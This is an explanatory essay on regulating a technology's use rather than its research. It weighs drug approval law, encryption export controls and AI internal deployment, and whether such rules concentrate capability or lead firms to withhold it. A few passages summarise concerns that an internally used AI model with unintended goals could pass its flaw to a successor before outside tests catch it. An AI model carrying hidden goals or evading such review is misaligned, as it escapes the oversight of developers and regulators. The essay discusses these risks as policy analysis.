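# Regulating the Use of a Technology but Not Its Research: Where Capability Has Accumulated

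## What does it mean to regulate use rather than research?

A government can regulate the people who use a technology, the people who develop it, or both. A rule on use applies when someone sells, exports or operates the technology, or gives it to patients or customers. A rule on research applies to experiments, development or publication, and can be a law or a condition on public funding. Drug law, export law and aviation law consist largely of rules on use. Lawmakers are still deciding how to combine the two kinds of rule for artificial intelligence (AI), and they get conflicting advice.

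Matt Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it. Perault writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups. The argument rests partly on history. A killer faces the same murder charge whatever the weapon, and no legislature has created special rules for making hammers. Congress also put no obligations on TCP/IP, HTTP or SMTP, the protocols behind the internet, the web and email. Developers could build on them freely, and the law dealt with anyone who used the result to commit a crime. Perault thinks the same approach would cover most harm from AI, because statutes on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already apply to people who use it, though prosecutors may lack the training and money to enforce them. Perault also argues that rules on development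 would leave fewer companies able to build models, because start-ups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated rule as large companies can. A later a16z podcast episode, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, adds that rules on development are hard to define and soon out of date in a field where people still dispute what counts as AI.

Others fear that rules aimed only at release leave the strongest systems inside the companies that make them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, appeared after the AI company Anthropic had kept its model Claude Mythos from the public for four months while using it internally. The essay warns about the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use. A model used internally can help build its successor. If that model has goals its makers did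 not intend, or serves only a handful of people, the successor may inherit the fault before any customer sees it, and a test at release comes too late. The essay therefore tentatively advises against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use. It acknowledges that release gives rivals a research tool and could help people who want to build weapons, but judges the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos to be low.

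The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that governments should demand safety guarantees before development begins, which would be a rule on research. Its reason is that by the time a laboratory's tests show that a system is dangerous, the laboratory already has it, and somebody may steal it or release it by accident.

"Regulating use" can mean either punishing misuse or requiring permission first. Perault proposes punishing harmful use after the fact, which leaves companies as free to release a model as to develop it. The mid-2026 essay is mostly about rules and decisions that hold a model back until it passes a test, though it also suggests that liability for harm would probably make companies slower to release models but no slower to use them in-house. The two therefore disagree less directly than their titles suggest. The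 law on drugs, encryption exports, drones and gene therapy mainly requires permission first, so the history of those technologies is only indirectly relevant to Perault's proposal.

That history also complicates Perault's account of the past. In the decades when TCP/IP went unregulated, the US government classed much encryption as a munition. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials even applied the export rules to academic research at open scientific meetings in the United States.

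### Where a rule can attach

The law treats the stages of a new drug's development very differently. A chemist in the United States can test a new compound in cells or laboratory animals without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission. The regulation § 312.2 Applicability, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), exempts drugs intended solely for such tests, provided that the sender follows the shipping rules. FDA's *Drugs for investigational use in laboratory research animals or in vitro tests* prescribes the warning label, which ends "Not for use in humans." A clause like the one in § 312.2, which excludes research and development from a law, is called a research exemption.

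The exemption ends when the drug is first tested in people. Before a trial, the company must send the FDA its animal toxicity data, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the study, with an assurance that an ethics board will review the plan. Junod explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that this filing is technically an exemption too, because it excuses the company from the approval that a drug would otherwise need. A trial is an experiment in which patients receive the drug, so it fits the definitions of both research and use. Anyone who cites drug law as a model of regulating use has to decide which of the two to count trials as.

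The next stage is sale, which the law allows only after a regulator has authorised the product, a step called premarket approval. The rules loosen again after approval. A doctor who prescribes the drug for a condition its label does not mention is practising medicine, and the regulation on investigational drugs does not apply.

Congress and the FDA developed this arrangement in steps, regulating drugs at earlier stages after disasters. The federal law of 1906 covered little more than adulteration and labels. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring a safety review before sale, although a company could start selling if the FDA had not responded after 60 days.

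The FDA still did little to regulate trials, and the sedative thalidomide exposed this gap. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, refused to approve the drug. But the company that hoped to sell it had already given it to 1,200 American doctors, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and Junod notes that patients took these samples without knowing that the drug was experimental. The agency links thalidomide to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. The rule on sale had kept the drug off the market but did not prevent harm from its use before sale. In 1962 Congress required proof that a drug is effective, in addition to proof that it is safe, and regulations issued in 1963 put human trials under the FDA's control.

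AI development follows roughly the same sequence: a developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, and customers run it. But AI also has a stage that drugs barely have, called internal deployment or internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it already performs tasks and generates value. An AI company can put an unreleased model to work on its own code and experiments, whereas a drug company can do little with an unapproved compound except study it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited from product regulation the assumption that development ends before use begins, with duties starting at market entry. They point out that drug law no longer works that way, since companies must show the FDA their trial protocols before and during testing.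 Nuclear regulation does not work that way either, since it puts federal inspectors inside operating plants.

Export control requires government permission to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, whether the technology is still being researched or already in use. US law in the 1990s did not limit the domestic use or import of encryption. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the administration used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, counting on most companies not wanting to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. The rules also covered "technical data", meaning information about cryptography apart from any product. Because foreigners could attend a lecture in the United States, officials could treat a talk on cryptography as an export.

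### Two kinds of accumulation, and five outcomes

Capability here means the working ability to make or do something. It can reside in people, knowledge, equipment or software, and it counts whether or not it is for sale. Accumulation means that a few organisations hold a growing share of capability, or that the gap widens between what they hold and what others can obtain.

Concentration means that fewer organisations produce the innovations, even if they sell all of them. Withholding means that an organisation has a working capability and does not release it. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. In their 1977 paper *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies that introduced at least one new chemical entity, a compound not previously marketed, in the United States. There were 51 from 1957 to 1961 and 23 from 1967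 to 1971. The count is a fairly good measure of concentration, but it cannot show whether companies were withholding working drugs, because every drug in it had reached the market. Withholding can also be widespread without concentration, as it would be if ten equally strong AI developers each kept their best model in-house.

In the argument about start-ups, Perault predicts concentration, while the mid-2026 essay predicts withholding. The drug figures are therefore more relevant to Perault's concern than to the essay's, but they do not entirely support Perault's case, because the 1962 law regulated sales and trials, not laboratory work. If that law did reduce the number of innovators, rules on use can burden small companies too.

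Withholding is also hard to interpret, because a law is only one possible reason for it. Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily. Other organisations may keep a capability to themselves for profit or secrecy, and would do so under any rule.

When a rule restricts use, capability may gather in companies, usually those with enough money to cover the delay and paperwork. It may also gather in state laboratories, which can often keep using technology that private firms may not sell. This accumulation was close to the purpose of US encryption controls, while in drug law any accumulation was a side effect. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded that the encryption controls served to delay the worldwide spread of strong cryptography and to let the government watch and influence commercial development.

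Capability may also relocate, meaning that research, testing or production shifts to a country with looser rules, as when American drug companies began to test more of their compounds abroad first. Relocation can happen together with concentration, and probably did in drugs, because a company with foreign plants and subsidiaries can move more easily than one without them.

A fourth possibility is that capability spreads through open research, beyond the control of those who wanted to contain it. Diffie and Landau (2002) call the attempt to bring cryptographic research under government control "a dramatic failure". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, had hoped a committee would propose legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers. Lastly, nobody may build the technology, because the market that would have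 paid for the research is closed. This outcome leaves the least evidence, so an observer can easily conclude, mistakenly, that the technology was never going to work.

### What the four main cases restricted

The longest records come from drugs, encryption, drones and gene therapy. The table describes the main American rules.

| Technology | What the rule restricted | What it left free | Where it touched research after all |
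|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, from 1938 | Sale without a safety review; from 1962, sale without proof that the drug works | Discovery, and tests in cells and animals; prescribing an approved drug for another condition | Human trials, under FDA control since 1963 |
| Encryption, 1970s to 1990s | Export of products and technical data without a licence | Domestic use and imports | Talks at scientific meetings; secrecy orders on patent applications; NSA review of grant proposals |
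| Drones, from the 2000s | Commercial flights without permission; routine flights out of the operator's sight; export of large long-range models | Design, simulation and indoor flight | Outdoor test flights; sharing controlled technical data with foreigners |
| Gene therapy and embryo editing | Treating patients without FDA authorisation; starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Work on cells and animals; privately funded embryo research in many states | Human trials; a ban on federal money for research that destroys embryos |

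None of the four is a pure rule on use, and encryption is the furthest from one. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a case from 1977, when the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. While the order was in force, the government was regulating an academic's invention that nobody had yet sold or exported.

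This mixture limits what the cases can prove. If American laboratories fell behind in embryo research, for example, the cause might be the funding ban, which is a rule on research, rather than the restriction on clinical use.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a rule made capability accumulate requires at least measurements from before and after the rule, and what is measured has to match the claim. Concentration can be measured by the number of innovating companies, and relocation by the country of first testing. Measuring withholding requires comparing what an organisation can do with what it lets others have.

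Even a clear change after a law is passed is, by itself, weak evidence that the law caused it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, considers several explanations for why the United States was getting fewer new drugs. Tighter regulation was one. But the decline may have been an illusion, with only unimportant drugs disappearing, or the discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easy opportunities. The thalidomide disaster could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and advances in pharmacology could have made testing more expensive under any law.

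The economist Sam Peltzman had earlier fitted a model to the years up to 1962, used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the new law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues objected that the model left out most of the other possible causes, so any effect of those causes would be mistaken for an effect of regulation.

They compared the United States with Britain, whose drug companies were similar in most ways but worked under a very different regulatory system. If scientific opportunities were running out, drug development should have declined in both countries, and an extra decline in the United States would point to American law. The design is good, but it has two weaknesses. Junod records that countries around the world revised their drug laws after thalidomide, so Britain may show the effect of a milder tightening rather than of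 no tightening. The same multinational companies also operated in both countries. If an American rule pushes research into Britain, the British figures improve, and the comparison overstates how much research the world has lost.

Withholding is harder to study than anything in the drug data, because the organisation that withholds a capability usually controls the evidence about it. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI system in internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage and outside analysis that a product on the market does. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Outsiders learn about them mostly from company statements and leaks or, for state agencies, from disclosures that may come decades late.

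## Why would a rule on use make capability build up, and why might it not?

A rule on use leaves research legal, but it can still change how much research companies do and which companies do it. Developers decide what to build partly by what they expect to gain from it, and the rule changes that expected gain. A small model of this decision produces most of the outcomes described above. In the model, concentration and withholding arise under quite different conditions.

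### One developer's decision

Suppose a developer can create a product by spending R on research. Selling it would earn S after the ordinary costs of manufacturing and marketing. Meeting the rule costs A, which includes tests, paperwork and the income lost while a regulator decides. The developer can also use the product privately, and that use is worth V. For example, a chemical company might use a catalyst in its own plant without selling it. Assume for now that the rule does not apply to private use.

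Once the product exists, the developer releases it if S exceeds A. The earlier decision, whether to do the research at all, has to count both sources of value. The developer builds if

V + max(0, S − A) > R

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The zero is there because nobody has to release a product at a loss.

The table shows four projects, each with R = 100. With no rule, A would be zero, and the developer would build and sell in every case.

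| Project | S | A | V | V + max(0, S − A) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, moderate rule | 250 | 120 | 0 | 130 | Builds and sells |
| Small firm, moderate rule | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 | Does not build |
| Heavy rule, no private use | 250 | 260 | 0 | 0 | Does not build |
| Heavy rule, valuable private use | 250 | 260 | 150 | 150 | Builds and keeps |

The moderate rule causes concentration because it costs both firms the same, but only the large one sells enough to cover the cost of both compliance and research. Everything the large firm makes still reaches the market.

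This result depends on A being a fixed cost, the kind Perault worries about for start-ups. If the rule instead cost each firm 48% of its sales, the large firm would still pay 120, but the small one would pay only 96, have 104 left and build.

Under the heavy rule, releasing a product always loses money, so the developer never builds one that has no private use. If private use is worth V = 150, it covers the cost of the research without any sales, so the developer builds the product but withholds it.

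A developer who plans from the start to keep a product for its own use needs V to exceed R, because private use alone has to repay the research. If V is below R, the developer builds only when it expects to sell. An unapproved drug is worth little to its maker, so the model predicts that drug law would reduce the number of innovators without causing companies to withhold many finished drugs. Withholding is more likely with a product such as a code-breaking method, which is useful to its owner because nobody else has it.

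The exception is a rule adopted after the product is built. Suppose a developer with S = 250 and V = 10 builds while there is no rule, and the legislature then sets A at 260. The research money is already spent, so the developer keeps the product for the little it is worth in-house. This kind of withholding should fade, since nobody would start a second project on those terms.

Release often reduces V, because rivals can study or copy what they can buy. The model so far also leaves out this loss. If the loss is L, the developer releases the product only if S − A exceeds L. Suppose S = 250, V = 150 and L = 60. Without a rule, the developer releases the product. At A = 200, it keeps the product to itself, because sales would exceed the cost of the rule by only 50, which is less than L. If L is larger than S, it keeps the product to itself with or without a rule.

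AI researchers describe much the same trade-off. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them about whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. The common reasons for expecting companies to withhold these models were that release would help competitors (12 interviews) and that serving customers would use up scarce computing power (10). The need for revenue, also raised in 10, was a reason to expect release. These were forecasts, not observations of what companies did. None of the three reasons depends on a rule, so attributing withholding to a rule requires evidence that the rule made a difference.

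### The state, the border and open publication

Now suppose the heavy rule covers operating the product as well as selling it, as rules on flying do. A government agency that would gain 150 from using it must pay 260 for permission, so the agency does not build it either. If the legislature exempts the state's own use, the agency pays only the research cost of 100 and goes ahead, while private firms stay out. Capability should then build up in state laboratories, and also in contractors, because the exemption gives a company one customer the rule does not cover.

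Relaxing the rule tests the prediction fairly well. If the rule produced the state's lead, private firms should then start to catch up. A lead that persists for many years suggests that the state was ahead for another reason, such as a larger budget.

Looser rules abroad can change the result for the small firm in the table, which clears only 80 at home. If a foreign market is worth 170 to the firm, the foreign rule costs 30 and moving costs 20, the firm clears 120 and builds abroad. The model therefore predicts relocation, with activity falling more at home than worldwide. If moving costs 60 instead, the firm again clears only 80 and gives up. Moving might cost close to nothing for a large company that already has a foreign subsidiary.

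Which activities move abroad should depend on what triggers the rule. Premarket approval is required to sell a product in a country, so a company that moves its laboratory abroad still needs approval before it can sell at home. Trials and first launches are therefore most likely to move. Export controls apply to products leaving the country. A company that develops and makes its product elsewhere may not need a licence, and a foreign rival never needed one, so production and engineering jobs are more at risk.

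Open publication lowers R. Suppose university researchers publish a method that cuts the cost of the research from 100 to 30 for everyone else. The small firm still clears 80 under the moderate rule, so it now builds. Under the heavy rule, selling remains unprofitable, but anyone whose private use is worth more than 30 can build a copy. The original holder also loses whatever part of V came from being the only one with the capability. Publication should therefore spread capability even where the rule keeps products off the market, and counting only products on sale would miss this spread.

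How far capability spreads depends on how much of R a paper can replace. If most of the cost is equipment, trials or skill acquired through practice, publication might reduce R only to 90, and the small firm would still stay out. Publication should therefore matter more for an algorithm than for a treatment that needs a specialised factory. Someone must also be willing to publish. A company that expects rivals to copy its work has reason not to, so much of the publishing is left to universities. A rule on research that restricts what academics can publish would remove this way of spreading capability, and might produce a build-up that the rule on use alone would not have produced.

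### Do later costs really reduce earlier research?

The model assumes that a burden imposed only after a project succeeds will discourage people from starting it. Some of the most careful evidence comes from French labour law. A French company with 50 or more employees must create a works council, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and take on several other duties that smaller companies don't have. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study whether the prospect of these extra duties makes companies innovate less.

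The data cover 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 that had between 10 and 100 employees when first observed. The share of firms holding a patent rises with size almost in a straight line until just below 50 employees, where it drops. Above the 50-employee threshold, the share rises again, but less steeply.

Firms with 49 employees might differ in other ways from firms of similar size, so the researchers added a stronger test. They calculated how foreign demand for each exporting manufacturer's products had changed, based on what the firm sold, and where, when it first appeared in the customs records. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than the others, which is consistent with avoiding growth beyond 49 employees.

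Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy by treating the duties as a tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. The line relating patents to size is 94.9% as steep above 50 employees as below 45. In their model that ratio equals (1 − t)², where t is the tax rate, so the duties act like a tax of about 2.6%. Such a tax reduces total innovation by about 5.7%. Four-fifths of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less at a given size, and about a tenth from fewer new firms entering.

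The 5.7% is much less certain than the drop at the threshold because it depends on extrapolating to firms far from the threshold. When the researchers allowed for statistical error in the two slopes, the middle half of the resulting estimates ran from about 1% to 10.5%. The effect also appears only in minor inventions. Patents in the most-cited tenth of their field showed no significant fall, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention large enough to make crossing worthwhile. The study measured patents, so it could not have detected inventions that firms kept secret.

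A labour rule is only indirect evidence about rules on use. The French duties depend on how many people a company employs, whatever it makes, and they don't require permission for any product. A company can avoid them by staying small, whereas a drug company can avoid premarket approval only by not selling. The French law also spares the smallest companies, which a fixed approval cost burdens most. The study therefore supports the general assumption that firms anticipate regulatory costs, but it can't show that a rule on use leads to concentration.

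American rules on medical devices come closer. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the strictest, generally requires approval supported by clinical evidence, while most Class II devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of mostly young companies that reported average FDA-related costs of $75 million for the Class III route and $24 million for Class II. Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II therefore cuts A substantially.

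Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved in this way on its own initiative, and compared them with similar types that were not moved. Patent filings and submissions of new devices both more than doubled relative to the comparison groups. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, from a low base, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The smallest companies also had the largest increases in patenting. This is what the model predicts when a fixed cost falls, and it suggests that A is higher for newcomers, who have to learn the procedure as well as pay for it. Moving devices from Class II to the lightest class, where there was less cost to remove, had a weaker effect. Patenting rose by 62%, which was not statistically significant against the comparison group that Rogers prefers.

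The timing hints at outcomes besides concentration. Patents rose gradually, as they would if companies were starting new research, but submissions jumped immediately. Rogers suggests that some companies had already developed products that were too costly to take through approval, and that others brought in devices already approved in the European Union, where the rules were looser. The first would be a form of withholding and the second a sign of relocation. Rogers does not measure how much either contributed.

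In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution doubts that the Class III results apply widely. He points out that the devices the FDA chose to move differ greatly from the rest of Class III. They were also established types of device, so the results concern improvements to known technology, and approval costs could have a larger or smaller effect on something radically new. Imposing a rule also does not necessarily have the opposite effect to lifting one, because companies that have already built factories and hired researchers may carry on for some time.

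### What the model leaves out

The model treats V as safe, but private use exposes a secret to employees and contractors. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2026) studies how oil and gas companies handle this risk when they choose chemicals for hydraulic fracturing. Some American states make companies disclose the ingredients used in each well unless they can show that an ingredient is a trade secret, so there is a public record of which wells used secret ingredients.

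In 2016, a federal law strengthened trade secret protection. In the three states where this changed the law most, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points, according to an article on the study, INSEAD Knowledge's *Want More Innovation?* The article's explanation is that companies had not been using their most advanced recipes, even in their own wells, for fear of leaks. A capability can therefore go unused without any rule on use, and better protection of secrets can raise V enough to bring it into use while keeping it secret from the public.

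Staff who change employers take capability with them. This reduces R for the new employer, much as publication does, but it benefits only one rival. Some American states have limited such moves by adopting a doctrine that lets a company restrict an inventor's next job if the inventor would inevitably disclose its secrets there. Hsu, Barankay and Contigiani (2018) compared inventors in those states with inventors elsewhere and found that the doctrine harmed innovation, as measured by patents. This is hard to reconcile with the fracking result, though one study measured patents and the other measured the use of secrets. In the model, a company's lead may therefore depend on employment law as well as on the rule being studied.

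Theft also spreads capability, and a thief incurs neither R nor A. A withheld product may therefore end up with the people least likely to obey a rule on its use. This risk is part of the Centre for Future Generations' argument for regulating AI before development.

The model also assumes that a product is finished when the research ends. But customers find faults and think of uses the maker did not expect. A developer that withholds a product learns none of this, and a competitor selling in a country with looser rules may overtake it. To that extent, S understates the value of release, and withholding should be less common, or shorter, than the model predicts.

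The developer can also learn from private use. If using one result in-house reduces the cost of the next project from 100 to 70, the developer can take on a project worth 80 that a rival whose cost is still 100 would refuse. After several rounds, the gap between them could be wide even though the rule has not changed. The mid-2026 essay's concern about AI models that help build their successors is about this kind of compounding, which a single-round model can't represent.

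Finally, developers respond to expected rules as well as current ones. A company that expects A to rise from 120 to 260 before its product is ready may never start, so research can fall before the law passes. Someone comparing the years before and after would see that the decline began before the law and might wrongly conclude that the law didn't cause it. A company that expects A to fall may finish its product and wait, which would look like withholding in the meantime. This was less of a problem for Rogers, because companies could not easily predict which devices the FDA would reclassify or when, and the devices it later reclassified had shown no unusual trend beforehand. A law that a legislature debates for several years gives companies much more warning.

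## Did drug approval law concentrate drug research in large companies?

American drug companies could anticipate the 1962 amendments because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959. *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, traces much of the law to those hearings. The annual number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law passed, as FDA officials later pointed out to economists who blamed the law. Even so, the evidence that the amendments concentrated innovation in large companies is fairly strong for the first decade, but much weaker for later decades, when small companies became a major source of new drugs under the same basic law.

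### What the 1962 law added

Before 1962, the FDA took about seven months on average to review a drug's safety, and testing in people was almost unsupervised. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on the dispute over the 1962 amendments, a company distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, including at least 624 pregnant women.

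The amendments changed the rules for both selling and testing drugs. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which meant adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including tests in patients. Doctors' testimonials, which had made up much of the evidence before, were no longer enough. The FDA could also stop a trial, and a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not responded within 60 days. The amendments did not restrict laboratory discovery, but a compound could not become a medicine until someone had paid for the trials.

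The length of a company's submissions is a rough measure of the burden. According to Seidman, the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Lewis Sarett that the cost of developing a new compound rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. The share of compounds entering human trials that reached the market fell from about one in three in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten by the early 1970s.

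### Fewer innovators, and a larger share for the biggest

Besides counting innovating firms, Grabowski and Vernon added up the sales of each new chemical entity in its first three full years on the market, and called the total "innovational output." The British figures in the table come from Grabowski's 1976 book *Drug Regulation and Innovation* and leave out drugs used mainly in hospitals. The "four largest firms" are the four with the highest total drug sales in each country.

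| Measure | US 1957–61 | US 1962–66 | US 1967–71 | Britain 1962–66 | Britain 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 | 115 | 95 |
| Firms with at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 | 48 | 44 |
| Innovational output ($ million) | 1,220 | 739 | 727 | – | – |
| Four largest firms' share of innovational output | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% | 39.9% | 14.5% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 29.5% |

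The fall from 51 American innovating firms to 23 is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears. When launches drop by two-thirds, a firm that used to launch one compound every few years will often launch none in a five-year period, even if launches fall at the same rate in large and small firms. Compounds per innovating firm also fell, from 4.6 to 3.3.

The largest firms' share of innovation is better evidence. In 1957–61 the four largest American drug firms produced about as much innovation as their size would suggest. By 1967–71 they produced nearly half of the innovation with about a quarter of the sales. Their innovative output rose from roughly $293 million to $354 million, while other firms' fell by 60%, from $927 million to $373 million.

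This shift came late. The four largest firms still had only a quarter of innovational output in 1962–66. A delay is plausible, because drugs already in development when the law passed took years to succeed or fail, and the FDA's reviews kept getting longer until about 1967. But the delay also makes it harder to rule out other causes.

Britain moved in the opposite direction. Its four largest firms lost most of their share of innovation, and the number of innovating firms barely changed. If science had become harder in a way that favoured big laboratories, Britain should have seen some of the same concentration. But the four firms' share moved by 25 percentage points in five years without any comparable law, so a few successful drugs can probably change this measure a lot.

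Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested the effect of size more directly by comparing American firms with different research budgets, using British productivity trends to allow for causes common to both countries. Smaller firms suffered "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest firms had only moderate falls and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. The simple model of a developer's decision predicted roughly this effect from a fixed cost.

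### How much of the extra cost came from the law?

Rising research costs, whatever their cause, could have concentrated research in large companies. Grabowski and colleagues' comparison with Britain gives an estimate of the law's contribution to the rise. For each country, they divided the number of compounds discovered and launched there by research spending about five years earlier. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, American productivity fell about sixfold, from 0.232 to 0.039 compounds per million dollars, while British productivity fell about threefold, from 0.408 to 0.144. If everything that hurt British research hurt American research equally, American regulation could explain the remaining factor of about two.

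They then fitted an equation for the logarithm of American productivity. They assumed that productivity after 1960 would otherwise have followed the British trend, a decline of about 15% a year, and added a term that switched on in 1962. The coefficient on that term was −0.85, which implies that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85). Replacing this term with the FDA's average review time gave about 1.9, and other versions, which allowed for lengthening development times, gave between 1.8 and 2.2. The researchers estimated that regulation accounted for somewhat more than a third of the total rise in cost.

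The method probably understates the law's effect in one respect, because it treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. British rules had tightened too, and British companies developed many drugs with American customers in mind. Later figures are also slight evidence that regulation lowered productivity. Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, and its productivity fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

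A more serious weakness is that the British data begin in 1960, only two years before the amendments. That is too short a period to establish that the two countries had been moving in parallel, and the calculation assumes they would have continued to. American productivity had already been declining by about 10% a year in the 1950s. A rough doubling is a reasonable estimate of the law's effect on cost, but it rests on one comparison country and little data from before the law.

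### Trials and launches went abroad before laboratories did

Louis Lasagna and William Wardell surveyed 15 large American firms that carried out 80% of the industry's research. Before 1966, these firms tested nearly all their new compounds in people in the United States first. By 1974, they tested about half of their new compounds abroad first.

Launches also shifted abroad. Grabowski and Vernon looked at compounds that American laboratories had discovered and that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, 38 of the 57 had reached American patients first. In 1972–74, only 8 of the 28 had, and 12 were not on the American market at all.

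American companies spent 5% of their research money abroad in 1961 and 15.4% in 1974, a slower shift than that of the activities the law regulated. This difference makes regulation a more convincing explanation than a general decline of American science. But regulation can't be the only explanation, since foreign drug sales were growing faster than American sales, which gave companies another reason to expand overseas.

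Two further rules gave multinational companies an advantage. The United States barred companies from exporting a drug for sale until the FDA had approved it, so a firm that wanted to launch a drug in Britain before then needed a factory outside the United States. The FDA was also unwilling to rely on foreign trials. A multinational could screen many compounds abroad and repeat the trials in the United States only for the few that succeeded, whereas a purely American firm would have needed a foreign partner to do the same. Each of the eight leading innovators of 1967–71 had plants in at least eight foreign countries.

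### Which drugs did patients lose?

The economist Sam Peltzman concluded from the decline that Congress should repeal the amendments. In a 1973 study, he estimated that they saved consumers about $100 million a year by reducing purchases of ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

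The small figure for savings depends on an argument about how doctors learn. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and demand would have dropped. But demand for new drugs four years after launch was about the same as at launch. He concluded from this and from experts' ratings that at most about 10% of new compounds had been ineffective, both before and after the law.

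Critics doubted that sales show whether a drug works. Some patients would recover anyway, so without a controlled experiment a doctor may never notice that a drug does nothing. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it.

The FDA replied that the country had lost only unimportant drugs, and that the number of significant new ones had stayed about level for 22 years. The agency's own records make this hard to assess. Grabowski sets out four lists of important drugs that it produced between 1971 and 1974, which include 21, 8, 9 and 4 drugs introduced in 1959. New compounds fell from 20% of American drug sales in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, a larger fall than one would expect if only trivial products had disappeared.

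Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that many of the lost drugs had never been developed. The second point is fair, but it makes the largest part of the claimed loss almost impossible to check.

The pharmacologist Wardell compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained. Two of the drugs at issue were practolol and oxprenolol, which some heart patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate propranolol, the American alternative. In the mid-1970s, however, practolol's maker withdrew the tablets from general use after they had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, so the American delay protected people in that case.

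Some of the delay came from the way officials applied the law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and agency staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them. The official distrusted the companies and thought the market already had enough drugs. FDA managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. The statute had not changed, so an estimate of the law's effects in its first decade includes the effects of how officials applied it.

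### Why did large companies get faster approvals?

Large companies also waited less time for a decision. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000, including many the agency had not approved. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from firms in the highest sales group and only 15% of those from small firms.

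The study found little support for the usual explanation, political influence. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the study accounted for how many drugs a firm had submitted before. Foreign firms, which cannot contribute directly to American campaigns, waited about two months less for approval than American ones. Older firms waited longer than younger ones, although established companies should have had the most influence.

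The FDA's familiarity with large firms better explains their faster approvals. Withdrawing a dangerous drug after approving it does not repair the agency's reputation, so reviewers have reason to wait when they know little about the applicant. A firm with about six more previous submissions than another could expect a decision about three months sooner. Carpenter and colleagues attribute between 30% and 55% of the large firms' advantage to familiarity. They attribute another 15% to 20% to the politics of disease, because well-organised patients and press coverage speed up approvals and large firms may be better at choosing drugs for those patients.

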